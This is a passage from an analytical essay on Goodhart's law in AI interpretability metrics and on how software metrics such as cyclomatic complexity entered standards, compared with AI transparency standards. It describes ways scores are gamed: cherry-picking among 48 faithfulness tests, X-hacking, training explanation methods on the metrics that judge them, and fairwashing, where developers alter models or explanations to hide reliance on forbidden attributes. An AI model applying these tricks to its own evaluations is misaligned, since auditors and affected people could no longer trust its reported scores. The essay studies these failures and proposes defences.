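Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy* points out that the researcher should still choose the top method, because its expected quality is the highest. But reporting its quality as 2 would be a mistake. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant as the easiest to beat, since Bayes' rule gives the correction. However, the correction requires an estimate of the error variance, which a single published score doesn't provide.

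It also matters how common very large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when errors are normally distributed. But if errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than that of quality, higher scores among the top scores tend to indicate lower quality. Scores that divide by a number close to zero are prone to huge errors, as with the circuits that scored tens of thousands of percent on single prompts.

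Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a system into a range where the usual relation between score and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limit. Among SAEs of ordinary size, good reconstruction from a few active latents may be a sign that the latents are useful, but it is no evidence of this in an SAE with a separate latent for every activation.

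In causal Goodhart, someone raises the score in a way that doesn't advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, so length correlates with quality, but choosing longer answers doesn't necessarily yield more informative ones. Programmers do the same when they split long functions in two just to pass a limit on cyclomatic complexity.

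Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with different goals. In a story that may be legend, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the reward. Writing a disclosure only to earn a point is a mild case. The other party can also influence the result just by choosing which options to show. Suppose a vendor has 50 explanations of its credit model and shows a buyer only those that flatter the vendor and happen to score well. The buyer sensibly picks the highest-scoring one and gets an explanation that suits the vendor.

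### Choosing the test after seeing the results

An evaluator can obtain a better number without touching the model or the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues analyse eight faithfulness scores for explanations of single decisions, all of which need altered inputs. Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, list three ways to remove a feature: replace it with noise, replace it with a baseline value, or fill it in by interpolation. The evaluator can also record the model's response as a probability or as a logit. One explanation can therefore receive

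8 × 3 × 2 = 48

different results, before anyone decides how many features to remove at a time. The ablation choices for circuits multiply in the same way.

Suppose an explanation is no better than a random one, and each of the 48 tests has a 5% chance of wrongly showing that it is better. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one favourable result would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁸, or about 91%. Faithfulness scores overlap, so the true figure is lower, but even ten independent tests would give a 40% chance.

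Researchers can also choose among baselines and ways of averaging. In the editing test by Korznikov and colleagues, a fully trained SAE did much better than one with a frozen decoder but no better than one with a soft-frozen decoder, and a researcher could truthfully report either comparison alone. For circuits, researchers can similarly choose whether to average before or after dividing.

*X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) extends the problem to the choice of model. The name comes from p-hacking, in which researchers try many statistical analyses and report only the significant ones. For each of 23 datasets, the team used SHAP to find the feature that mattered most to a standard model, then checked whether it stayed in the top three in more accurate models. For about a third of the datasets, they found no model in the time available that was more accurate and ranked the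 feature below the top three. For roughly another third, almost every more accurate model ranked it that low.

An analyst who wants to claim that a feature hardly matters can often find an accurate model that supports the claim. The SHAP values may even be faithful to that model, but the analyst misleads the reader by leaving out the other accurate models. An analyst can do this innocently by changing the settings until the results look right.

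### Training on the score

Researchers train SAEs to be sparse because they expect sparse latents to match single concepts, so training directly optimizes a proxy for interpretability. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found that this has a harmful side effect, which they called feature absorption (*A is for Absorption*, 2024).

The features "starts with S" and "short" are both present whenever the word "short" occurs. If a sparse autoencoder has a separate latent for each feature, both latents have to be active on that word, unless the direction of the "short" latent changes to include the "starts with S" direction. The "short" latent then supplies both features, and the "starts with S" latent can stay inactive.

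| Word | Active latents without absorption | Active latents with full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| "snake" | "starts with S" | "starts with S" |
| "short" | "starts with S" and "short" | "short" |

Chanin and colleagues proved that the penalty on activity favours this change. Let f_S and f_short be the directions of the two features, and let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). On the word "short", the general latent has activity 1 − δ, and the specific latent has activity 1 and direction f_short + δf_S. Together they give

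(1 − δ)f_S + (f_short + δf_S) = f_S + f_short

so the reconstruction is perfect for every δ. If the general feature occurs alone with probability p₁ and together with the specific one with probability p₂, the average activity is

p₁ + p₂(2 − δ)

In Chanin and colleagues' toy model, the general feature occurred alone in 20% of inputs (p₁ = 0.20) and together with the specific one in another 5% (p₂ = 0.05). The specific feature never occurred alone. Full absorption therefore lowers the average activity from 0.30 to 0.25. The proof allows the merged direction to grow longer. If a design fixes every direction at length 1, the specific latent must be √2 times as active, but the average still falls to 0.27. An SAE trained on such data showed absorption, but it recovered all the features when they occurred independently.

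The same thing happens in real models. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a latent was active on most words that start with S, but on "short" a latent for variants of that word was active instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, but it was so active that it contributed about as much of that direction as the general latent does on other words. When the researchers removed this component from the "short" latent, switching that latent off no longer significantly affected the model's ability to name the first letter. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in larger and sparser SAEs.

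The description "active on words that start with S" is then false for a seemingly arbitrary set of words. An auto-interpretability score would probably change little, because the positive test passages come from places where the latent is active, and the result on a random passage seldom depends on one of the exceptions. But someone using such a latent to detect deception would care most about the cases it misses.

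Absorption has since become a score itself. Karvonen and colleagues added it to their benchmark and extended it to partial absorption and to cases in which several latents share the absorbed feature. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares SAE designs using the first-letter test and a version for families of concepts. The second version is useful because a designer who optimized only for first letters might reduce absorption in spelling features and few others. The paper counts full absorption only if the activity of the general latents is below 10⁻⁸, so a design could avoid the label by keeping them faintly active. The paper therefore also reports an average that includes partial absorption.

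Researchers can train explanation methods directly on faithfulness scores. Guo and colleagues did this with DeepFaith, a network that assigns an importance value to each part of an input. They first trained it to imitate existing methods' explanations, which they had filtered using ten faithfulness metrics. Later they trained it to maximize one of those metrics, the correlation between the total importance of a group of parts and the change in the model's output when that group is removed. They then used the same ten metrics to compare DeepFaith with 8 to 14 other methods on 12 tasks. It had the best average rank on ten tasks and tied for the best on the other two.

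Training on a metric is reasonable if the metric tests the claim that readers take from an explanation. Guo and colleagues held out some inputs for testing but no metrics, so DeepFaith may be more faithful than its rivals or may just exploit errors that the ten metrics share. The ranks also don't show how low some scores are. For one ImageNet model, the correlation that DeepFaith was trained to maximize was only 0.026.

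Guo and colleagues support their approach with a theorem that an explanation is optimal on all ten metrics if it maximizes this correlation for every collection of groups. The theorem assumes that such an explanation exists, but none does for the review "wonderful, not boring". Deleting "boring" lowers the model's probability by 0.3 and deleting "wonderful" doesn't lower it at all, so "boring" must have the larger importance. But deleting "not" and "boring" together lowers it by 0.3, while deleting "not" and "wonderful" together lowers it by 0.8, so "wonderful" must have the larger importance.

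Scores can also decide which research continues. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a shift to "pragmatic interpretability", which measures progress on tasks related to safety. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post by the blogger yogesh, objects that if a field scores both understanding and task results, task results will determine which projects survive. The post raises this as a worry and does not show that it happens. Success on a real task provides the predictive validity that most interpretability scores lack, but it is evidence of understanding only if simpler methods fail at the same task.

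### Making a system look acceptable

A developer can also alter a model or its explanations to hide the system's reliance on a forbidden attribute. Sharma and colleagues summarize research demonstrating this, some of which concerns "fairwashing", the attempt to deceive measures of fairness. They also cite methods for detecting such attempts, and they expect laws that refer to explanations to increase the incentive to deceive.

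These are demonstrations by researchers, so they don't show how often companies do this, but they limit what a good score can prove. A lender that discriminates has a reason to make its notices look harmless, and a test designed to find honest mistakes may not catch it. An auditor therefore needs access to the system the lender actually uses, as well as the explanations it provides.

### Defences and their limits

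*Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends choosing with one proxy and estimating the quality of the choice with another whose errors are independent. In the earlier example, the chosen method scored 2 above average but had an expected quality of 1. A second metric with independent errors would correctly give 1 on average. If the two metrics shared half of their error variance, the second would give 1.5 on average. Metrics that replace pixels in the same way probably share errors, so the second metric should be of a different kind, such as a test of whether people can predict what the model will do. It also has to stay out of the selection process, because a developer who tries 20 versions and keeps the one that scores best on it has made it a target.

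Null models prevent a developer from taking credit for what a random system can do. Korznikov and colleagues propose that new designs should, at a minimum, clearly beat their frozen SAEs. But a trained SAE can beat a random one and still have latents that miss arbitrary words. The developer may also pick the null model that is easiest to beat, so someone should specify the null model before the test.

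An evaluator who fixes the metric, baseline and settings in advance can't pick from 48 results afterwards. But if the plan is public, the developer knows what to aim for. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) discusses secrecy, randomization, using a variety of metrics, and choosing the metric after the fact as ways to prevent gaming. To guard against both gaming by the developer and selective reporting by the evaluator, the evaluator can fix the test in a sealed plan that the developer sees only after submitting the model. However, the developer then can't point out mistakes in the test beforehand, and a test that evaluators use repeatedly is hard to keep secret.

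Outside evaluators have less reason to want a flattering result, though a company may still choose who evaluates it and what they see. Using several indicators helps if one can fail without the others failing too. DeepFaith's ten metrics offer little such protection, because they all depend on how the model responds to missing features, and Guo and colleagues tried to optimize all ten through one objective.

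*Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests guarding against extremal Goodhart by settling for a high score instead of the highest possible one. Results from Chanin and colleagues fit this advice. They found that single latents in Google's published SAEs tracked first letters best at moderate sparsity, with about 25–50 active latents in the earlier layers and 50–100 in the later ones. They caution against calling these values optimal because the results differ between letters. Adjusting the sparsity also didn't eliminate absorption.

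### Can people game a valid measurement?

A child who wants to stay home from school can hold a thermometer against a hot drink. The thermometer is a valid instrument, but the drink raises its reading just as a fever would.

Borsboom and colleagues require the attribute to cause variation in the score. This rules out proxies that merely correlate with the attribute, and it lets a developer raise the score honestly by improving the attribute. But the score can also have other causes. When the score S is the sum of quality Q and error E, the developer can raise either one. If one unit of quality takes ten weeks of work and one unit of favourable error takes one week, a developer who cares only about S will work on the error. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi call causality a central question in formalizing the law. The defences above are useful to the extent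 that they make favourable errors harder to produce than real improvements.

A score is hard to game when it directly counts the attribute it is meant to measure. For example, a programmer can lower the number of independent paths through a function only by removing paths from it. But when people use that number to measure how hard a program is to understand, programmers can easily game it by splitting functions, which lowers the number for each function without necessarily making the program easier to understand.

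Tests of how well people can predict a model's behavior can be gamed. Scores rise when people understand the model better, but also when explanations give away the answers or people practice on the kinds of questions in the test. An evaluator can block these shortcuts with new and unusual questions, but can't be sure there are no others.

Even a real improvement in the measured attribute may not serve the original purpose. A company that rewarded its researchers for high auto-interpretability scores might get SAEs full of latents that each respond to a single word. These latents would be easier to describe, but they might include fewer of the features that the model uses.

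## How scores enter standards and how they can mislead

A company that rewards a score mainly affects its own staff, but a standard or a law can impose a score on a whole industry, including people who had no part in choosing it. Cyclomatic complexity (v) entered official guidance within six years of McCabe's article, and its later history shows how much evidence standards writers have accepted as sufficient.

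### One metric, many limits

In 1982 the US National Bureau of Standards published *Structured Testing*, a guide to testing software with v. McCabe, by then at McCabe & Associates, wrote it, so the government's guidance on the metric came from its inventor. The Bureau's successor, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), paid for a new version, also called *Structured Testing* (Watson and McCabe, 1996). It advises organizations to limit v to 10 in every module or explain in writing why a module exceeds the limit. Experienced teams with good testing may choose a limit as high as 15.

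Watson and McCabe wrote that the limit of 10 has "significant supporting evidence" but cited no study there, though an appendix summarizes 21 papers and case studies. They also wrote that v and lines of code have "no consistent relationship", eight years after Shepperd tabulated strong correlations between the two. Those correlations matter because their main claim is that more complex modules contain more errors when other factors are equal, and length is the first factor one would have to hold equal.

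They were more careful about people who altered the metric. One developer divided v by the number of branches in a module's multiway decisions so that these decisions would count for less. Someone could then bring a module with a v of 90 under the limit of 10 by adding a ten-branch decision that did nothing. The addition would raise v to 99 under McCabe's rule, and dividing by 10 would reduce it to 9.9.

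Other organizations chose other numbers. FAA's *Software Quality Metrics* (1991), written for engineers who certify aircraft, had already suggested that a developer could set limits of 6, 8 and 10, with the strictest for the most critical modules. Lockheed Martin's *Joint Strike Fighter Air Vehicle C++ Coding Standards* (2005), the rules for the F-35 fighter's software, set a limit of 20. A group of carmakers recommends 10, according to MathWorks' *HIS Code Complexity Metrics*. ISO 26262, the international standard for safety in road vehicles, sets no limit. A table from its 2011 edition, which the tool vendor LDRA reproduces, lists "enforcement of low complexity" as highly recommended at all four safety levels but gives no number.

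When NASA (2022) revised its software rules, it made a complexity limit mandatory for safety-critical code. *SWE-220* requires such code to have a cyclomatic complexity (v) of 15 or lower, unless a manager or technical authority reviews the excess and waives the limit with reasons.

| Document | Limit on v | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FAA, 1991 | 6, 8 or 10, depending on how critical the module is | Suggestion |
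| Watson and McCabe, 1996 | 10, or up to 15 for well-prepared teams | Guidance |
| Lockheed Martin, 2005 | 20 | Coding rule |
| Carmakers' list | 10 | Recommendation |
| ISO 26262, 2011 | "Low complexity", no number | Highly recommended |
| NASA, 2022 | 15 | Requirement, with waivers |

Watson and McCabe held that errors become much more likely above a certain threshold of complexity. If anyone had located that threshold, these limits would probably agree more closely. Some variation is reasonable, since developers of a fighter jet may test more than other teams do. But one would then expect the strictest limits where failures are most serious, and a carmaker's limit of 10 is stricter than NASA's.

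The FAA's report doesn't always follow the evidence it discusses. It cites a study in which v had a correlation of only 12.7% with modularity, then lists modularity among the qualities for which v does comparatively well, citing industry acceptance. It also mentions that Kitchenham found no strong correlations between v and complexity in 1981. It warns that a metric usually gives only relative results unless someone has calibrated it on finished software of known quality. A fixed limit treats the score as absolute, so it needs that calibration.

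NASA's Chief Engineer first commissioned a study of whether safety-critical projects should have to use the metric, according to a NASA abstract. The handbook page for the resulting rule lists the study as a reference, but its own account of the evidence is weak. It says that v correlates with defects "particularly when program size is controlled" but names no study that found this. The size-controlled results from El Emam and from Xu and their colleagues suggest the opposite for closely related metrics and for v itself. The page also misquotes the NIST limit as 15, next to a sentence about the evidence for 10. It lists the 1999 loss of the Mars Polar Lander as a relevant lesson without giving a complexity score for the lander's software.

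ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 22/WG 23, an international working group on vulnerabilities in programming languages, reviewed the fighter's coding rules and classed the metric's limit of 20 as a "style issue" rather than a matter of safety. A later index from the group still recommended linking the rule to a clause of its guidance (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 22/WG 23, 2016).

### A standard for validating metrics

Software engineers also had a standard for checking metrics before use, IEEE 1061 (IEEE, 1998), which replaced a 1992 edition. An online copy of its text, titled *Software Quality Metrics*, acknowledges that predictive metrics "were seldom validated".

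IEEE 1061 distinguishes a quality factor, such as reliability, from a metric that predicts it. The factor needs a direct metric, such as mean time to failure (MTTF), the average time a program runs before it fails. Engineers usually can't measure the factor directly until late in a project, so they use a predictive metric such as v in the meantime. The standard has six criteria for deciding whether they may use a metric this way, and its examples use invented numbers.

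| Criterion | What the metric has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Explain enough of the variation in the factor (R²) | A correlation of 0.9 gives an R² of 0.81, above a threshold of 0.7 |
| Tracking | Move with the factor over time | MTTF rises from 1,000 to 1,500 hours as complexity falls from 8 to 6 |
| Consistency | Rank components as the factor does | MTTFs of 1,500, 1,000 and 800 hours go with complexities of 3, 5 and 7 |
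| Predictability | Forecast the factor accurately enough | A forecast of 1,200 hours and a result of 1,000 give an error of 20%, within a limit of 25% |
| Discriminative power | Separate good components from bad ones | Components with a complexity above 10 all have an MTTF below 1,000 hours, and the others don't |
| Reliability | Pass the other tests in a large enough share of applications | None |

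"Reliability" in the last row means repeated success at prediction, not agreement between repeated measurements. Tracking and consistency use rank correlations, so a metric can pass even if it puts some pairs in the wrong order, which the representation condition would not allow.

Under the standard, if a metric passes only the tracking test, engineers may use it only for tracking. They must validate any metric again before using it in another environment or application, and the project on which they validate it should resemble the one where they apply it. Results from a few NASA projects therefore could not justify a single limit for all of them.

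Other parts are much weaker. Users choose all the thresholds, so a team can choose ones that its favourite metric meets. None of the six criteria requires the metric to predict better than something simpler. If long modules fail more often, a line count could pass every test, and so could any metric that closely correlates with length. A team could therefore comply in full without learning whether v adds anything to a line count.

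The example for discriminative power also shows how little data might be enough. It tests the separation with a chi-square statistic and assumes a value of 5, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. When a limit separates two groups perfectly, as in the example, the ordinary chi-square statistic equals the number of components, so there were only five. If two were in one group and three in the other, perfect separation in the expected direction would have a 1 in 10 chance of occurring by luck, and the chi-square test is unreliable for so few cases.

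Kaner and Bond criticized the exemption for direct metrics, which the standard presumes to be valid. Mean time to failure (MTTF) depends on who uses the program, even though it looks like a direct metric. A word processor may rarely fail for a professional secretary and often fail for an occasional typist, and the average describes neither. Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure. In a word processor from 1981, LS scrolled by sentence and DL deleted a line, but DS deleted the whole screen. Users who expected DS to delete a sentence could lose hours of work, even though the program did what its manual described. If engineers don't count this as a failure, they will validate their predictive metrics against a record that understates how often the program fails.

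Kaner and Bond also called correlation a weak substitute for a causal model. They imagined a teacher who grades students by how close they sit to the front. If keen students choose the front rows, the grades might correlate with performance well enough to seem valid. But once the teacher announces the rule, everyone will change seats to get a better grade, and the correlation will no longer hold.

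IEEE reaffirmed the standard in 2009 and made it inactive in March 2020. Two years later NASA's limit on v came into force.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its partner, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), took a different route by publishing lists of measures. The ISO/IEC 9126 series divided software quality into six characteristics, such as reliability and maintainability, and listed measures for each. Annexes recommended ways to demonstrate validity that closely follow IEEE 1061. The 25000 series, which replaced it, keeps the same structure. Most of its measures are proportions. One, for modularity, is

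X = 1 − A/B

where A is the number of modules whose cyclomatic complexity exceeds a threshold and B is the number of modules. The user supplies the threshold. If 8 of 100 modules exceed it, X is 0.92. If a programmer cuts each of the 8 in half and all the halves pass, X rises to 1, whether or not the program has become more modular. A list like this gives people a common formula, but a measure's place on the list is not evidence that it measures the characteristic it appears under.

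### What the AI documents require

Standards writers and legislators have so far been more cautious about AI than NASA was about cyclomatic complexity (v). The main documents on transparency and explanation call for levels of transparency, documentation or explanations, but none sets a minimum interpretability score.

IEEE 7001-2021, on the transparency of autonomous systems, comes closest to a score. It defines levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, certification agencies, accident investigators, and expert advisers in legal proceedings. For users, level 1 requires documentation such as a manual, and level 2 adds interactive training. At level 3, users can ask the system why it just did something, and at level 4, they can ask what it would do in a given situation. At level 5, the system explains itself continuously and adapts to the user's needs. The levels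 are testable because an assessor checks whether the required feature is present, but a system can have that feature even if its explanations are inaccurate or nobody understands them.

NIST's *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (NIST IR 8312, 2021) is a voluntary framework. Its first three principles are that a system should give reasons for its outputs, that its audience should be able to understand those reasons, and that the reasons should correctly reflect how the system reached the output. The fourth is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it has enough confidence in its output. NIST keeps understandability (the second principle) separate from faithfulness (the third), whereas a single "explainability" score would combine them. NIST sets no minimum for either, and treats measures of explanation accuracy as work in progress.

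ISO and the IEC published two further documents in 2025. ISO/IEC TS 6254 describes methods of explanation and helps organizations match them to the aims of different people over a system's life. It offers process guidance and sets no pass mark. ISO/IEC 12792 is a taxonomy of information about an AI system, its context, its models and its data. Like the Foundation Model Transparency Index, it concerns disclosure, but it doesn't add the items up into a score.

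The EU's AI Act (2024) is binding. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, transparent enough that the organizations deploying them can interpret the output and use it properly. Developers must also supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and the metrics behind it and, where applicable, describe any features that help explain its output. The Act therefore requires figures for the system's accuracy, but not for how faithful or understandable its explanations are.

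Article 86 lets people demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in certain decisions about them and of the main elements of those decisions. The right applies when a decision is based on the system's output and has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article doesn't prescribe a method for selecting the main elements. US credit rules leave the same gap, so lenders can choose among several ways to pick the reasons in a credit notice.

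| Document | What it asks for | Evidence that explanations are good |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001-2021 | An ordered level for each group | The required feature is present |
| NIST IR 8312 | Adherence to four voluntary principles | No fixed test |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | A process for choosing methods | No minimum score |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | Documented information | No minimum score |
| AI Act, Article 13 | A suitable design and a document | Accuracy figures for outputs only |
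| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation for the person affected | No fixed test |

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn the Act's general wording into technical requirements. Once the EU has published the reference to such a standard, systems that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original April 2025 deadline. Their draft on transparency, prEN 18229-1, also covers logging and human oversight. Most duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission, citing the late standards, proposed postponing these duties until no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

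Requirements that don't specify a number may come to be judged by one. A car company that has to show "low complexity" needs a way to check it, and MathWorks' tool provides a limit of 10. An auditor who has to decide whether an explanation is "meaningful" will also need a way to check, and vendors already have many scores to offer.

### How a standard could go wrong

A standard can mislead readers by naming a metric after the attribute they care about. Suppose a standard required a circuit to have a "faithfulness" of at least 80%. The circuit for choosing between "Mary" and "John" would pass with its published score of 87%, but other ablations gave it scores from below 0% to above 100%, so a developer could comply by picking a favourable ablation. A clause that named the measured quantity, such as "share of the logit difference that remains when everything outside the circuit is replaced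 with its average", would be clumsier, but readers would be less likely to mistake it for a general guarantee.

Limits on AI capability could run into the same problem. The Next Web reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI had proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human ability, measured by perplexity (how well a model predicts text) ("OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get", November 2026). Jared Kaplan replied in Anthropic's "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

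Another mistake is to treat ordered levels as quantities. In IEEE 7001, level 4 is higher than level 2, but the definitions don't make it twice as transparent, and level 3 for users isn't equivalent to level 3 for accident investigators. Suppose a hospital averages the levels of two robots, one with level 5 for users and level 1 for investigators, and the other with level 3 for both. The averages are equal, but the first robot may leave investigators with very little to work from after an accident. The hospital can avoid this problem by setting a minimum level for each group. Checking whether a scale supports averaging takes minutes, and Flater (2018), in *Bad security metrics*, recommends a similar use of measurement theory to dismiss weak security metrics before an organization has invested much in them.

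Thresholds often come from whatever population someone happened to study. In Landman and colleagues' data, 97% of Java methods but only 86% of C functions were within McCabe's limit. *Influence of Software Complexity on ISO/IEC*, a talk on the vehicle standard, reports car software modules far above even a limit of 30. A limit that nearly all code in one industry meets may therefore produce constant exceptions in another, for reasons that have little to do with quality.

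The effect could be worse for AI models, because the meaning of a score may change with a model's size. Heap and colleagues found that auto-interpretability scores separated trained networks from random ones fairly well in small models but hardly at all in the largest. A committee could study small models, find a threshold that only trained networks pass, and write it into a standard. A large random network could then meet that standard.

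That would certify a method whose null model also passes, and the same can happen with a much simpler test. On SAEBench's detection task, a judge that always answers "no" is right about 71% of the time, so a standard that required 70% accuracy would certify a description the judge had ignored. Saliency metrics have the same weakness, since an edge detector that made no use of the network scored highest on one of them. A standards body could specify a null model, require developers to report its score next to their own, and set the threshold on the difference.

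A standard can also keep a metric in use after researchers have lost confidence in it. Shepperd published his critique in 1988, and the number of official limits on v grew afterwards. Companies had bought tools, written contracts and trained staff based on v, and each new rule could cite the earlier ones. NASA's page defends its limit partly on the grounds that it agrees with industry practice and other standards, but this is only evidence that the limit is popular, not that it is valid.

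Interpretability methods change faster than software metrics did. By 2026, some researchers had gone back from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to neurons. If a standard had required developers to report SAE scores in 2024, companies would now be producing those scores for auditors regardless of what researchers thought of them. An expiry date on the requirement would help if renewal required new evidence. IEEE 1061 shows the limits of a purely administrative review. IEEE reaffirmed the standard in 2009 and then let it lapse, but the metrics it was meant to check stayed in use.

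### The case for imperfect metrics

Standards writers who wait for a fully validated metric may wait decades, and meanwhile companies will report whatever suits them. A shared metric at least makes reports comparable. IEEE 982.1, as IEEE describes it, fixes the inputs and calculation for each of its dependability measures so that two organizations reporting the same quantity mean the same thing. It doesn't require anyone to use a particular measure, and it sets no thresholds. Interpretability could use a similar standard. The seven circuit papers that Miller and colleagues compared all measured faithfulness differently, and a common procedure would have removed that obstacle to comparing their results, even if it wasn't the best procedure.

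Cost is another argument for crude limits. An appendix to IEEE 1061 puts the cost of a full measurement programme at 1–5% of a project's software budget, and experiments with people would add to that. A crude limit costs almost nothing and still catches extreme cases. In the mailing-list discussion *What measures do you use*, an engineer describes a single method with over 3,400 lines and a cyclomatic complexity of over 2,400. The engineer argues that without any limit, an organization loses its ability to refuse such code.

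This is persuasive for extreme cases, where almost any metric would work. Lockheed Martin's rules also limit functions to 200 lines, which would have ruled out that method even without a limit on v. The example doesn't justify treating a function with a v of 16 differently from one with a v of 15, and a fixed limit changes what programmers do at that boundary. A written-explanation rule like NIST's handles these cases better than an absolute ban, because a programmer with a good reason can keep the function whole instead of splitting it.

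People may also need to use a metric before they can improve it. Thermometers improved that way, but only because investigators like Regnault compared the instruments and found their errors. Decades of limits on v have produced little knowledge of its errors, because a team that only has to keep v under 10 has no reason to record what happens to its code afterwards.

A standards body could require developers to record outcomes alongside scores. NASA's waivers already identify the functions that exceed the limit of 15 and the reasons for allowing them. If the agency also tracked defects, it could compare waived functions with compliant ones of the same length to judge whether the limit is sensible. For AI explanations, the first edition of a standard could specify the procedure and require scores for null models, without setting a pass mark. Developers would report their results along with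 an outcome that matters, such as how often loan officers catch the system's mistakes. A committee could then set a threshold in the second edition, or drop the metric if it did not predict those outcomes.
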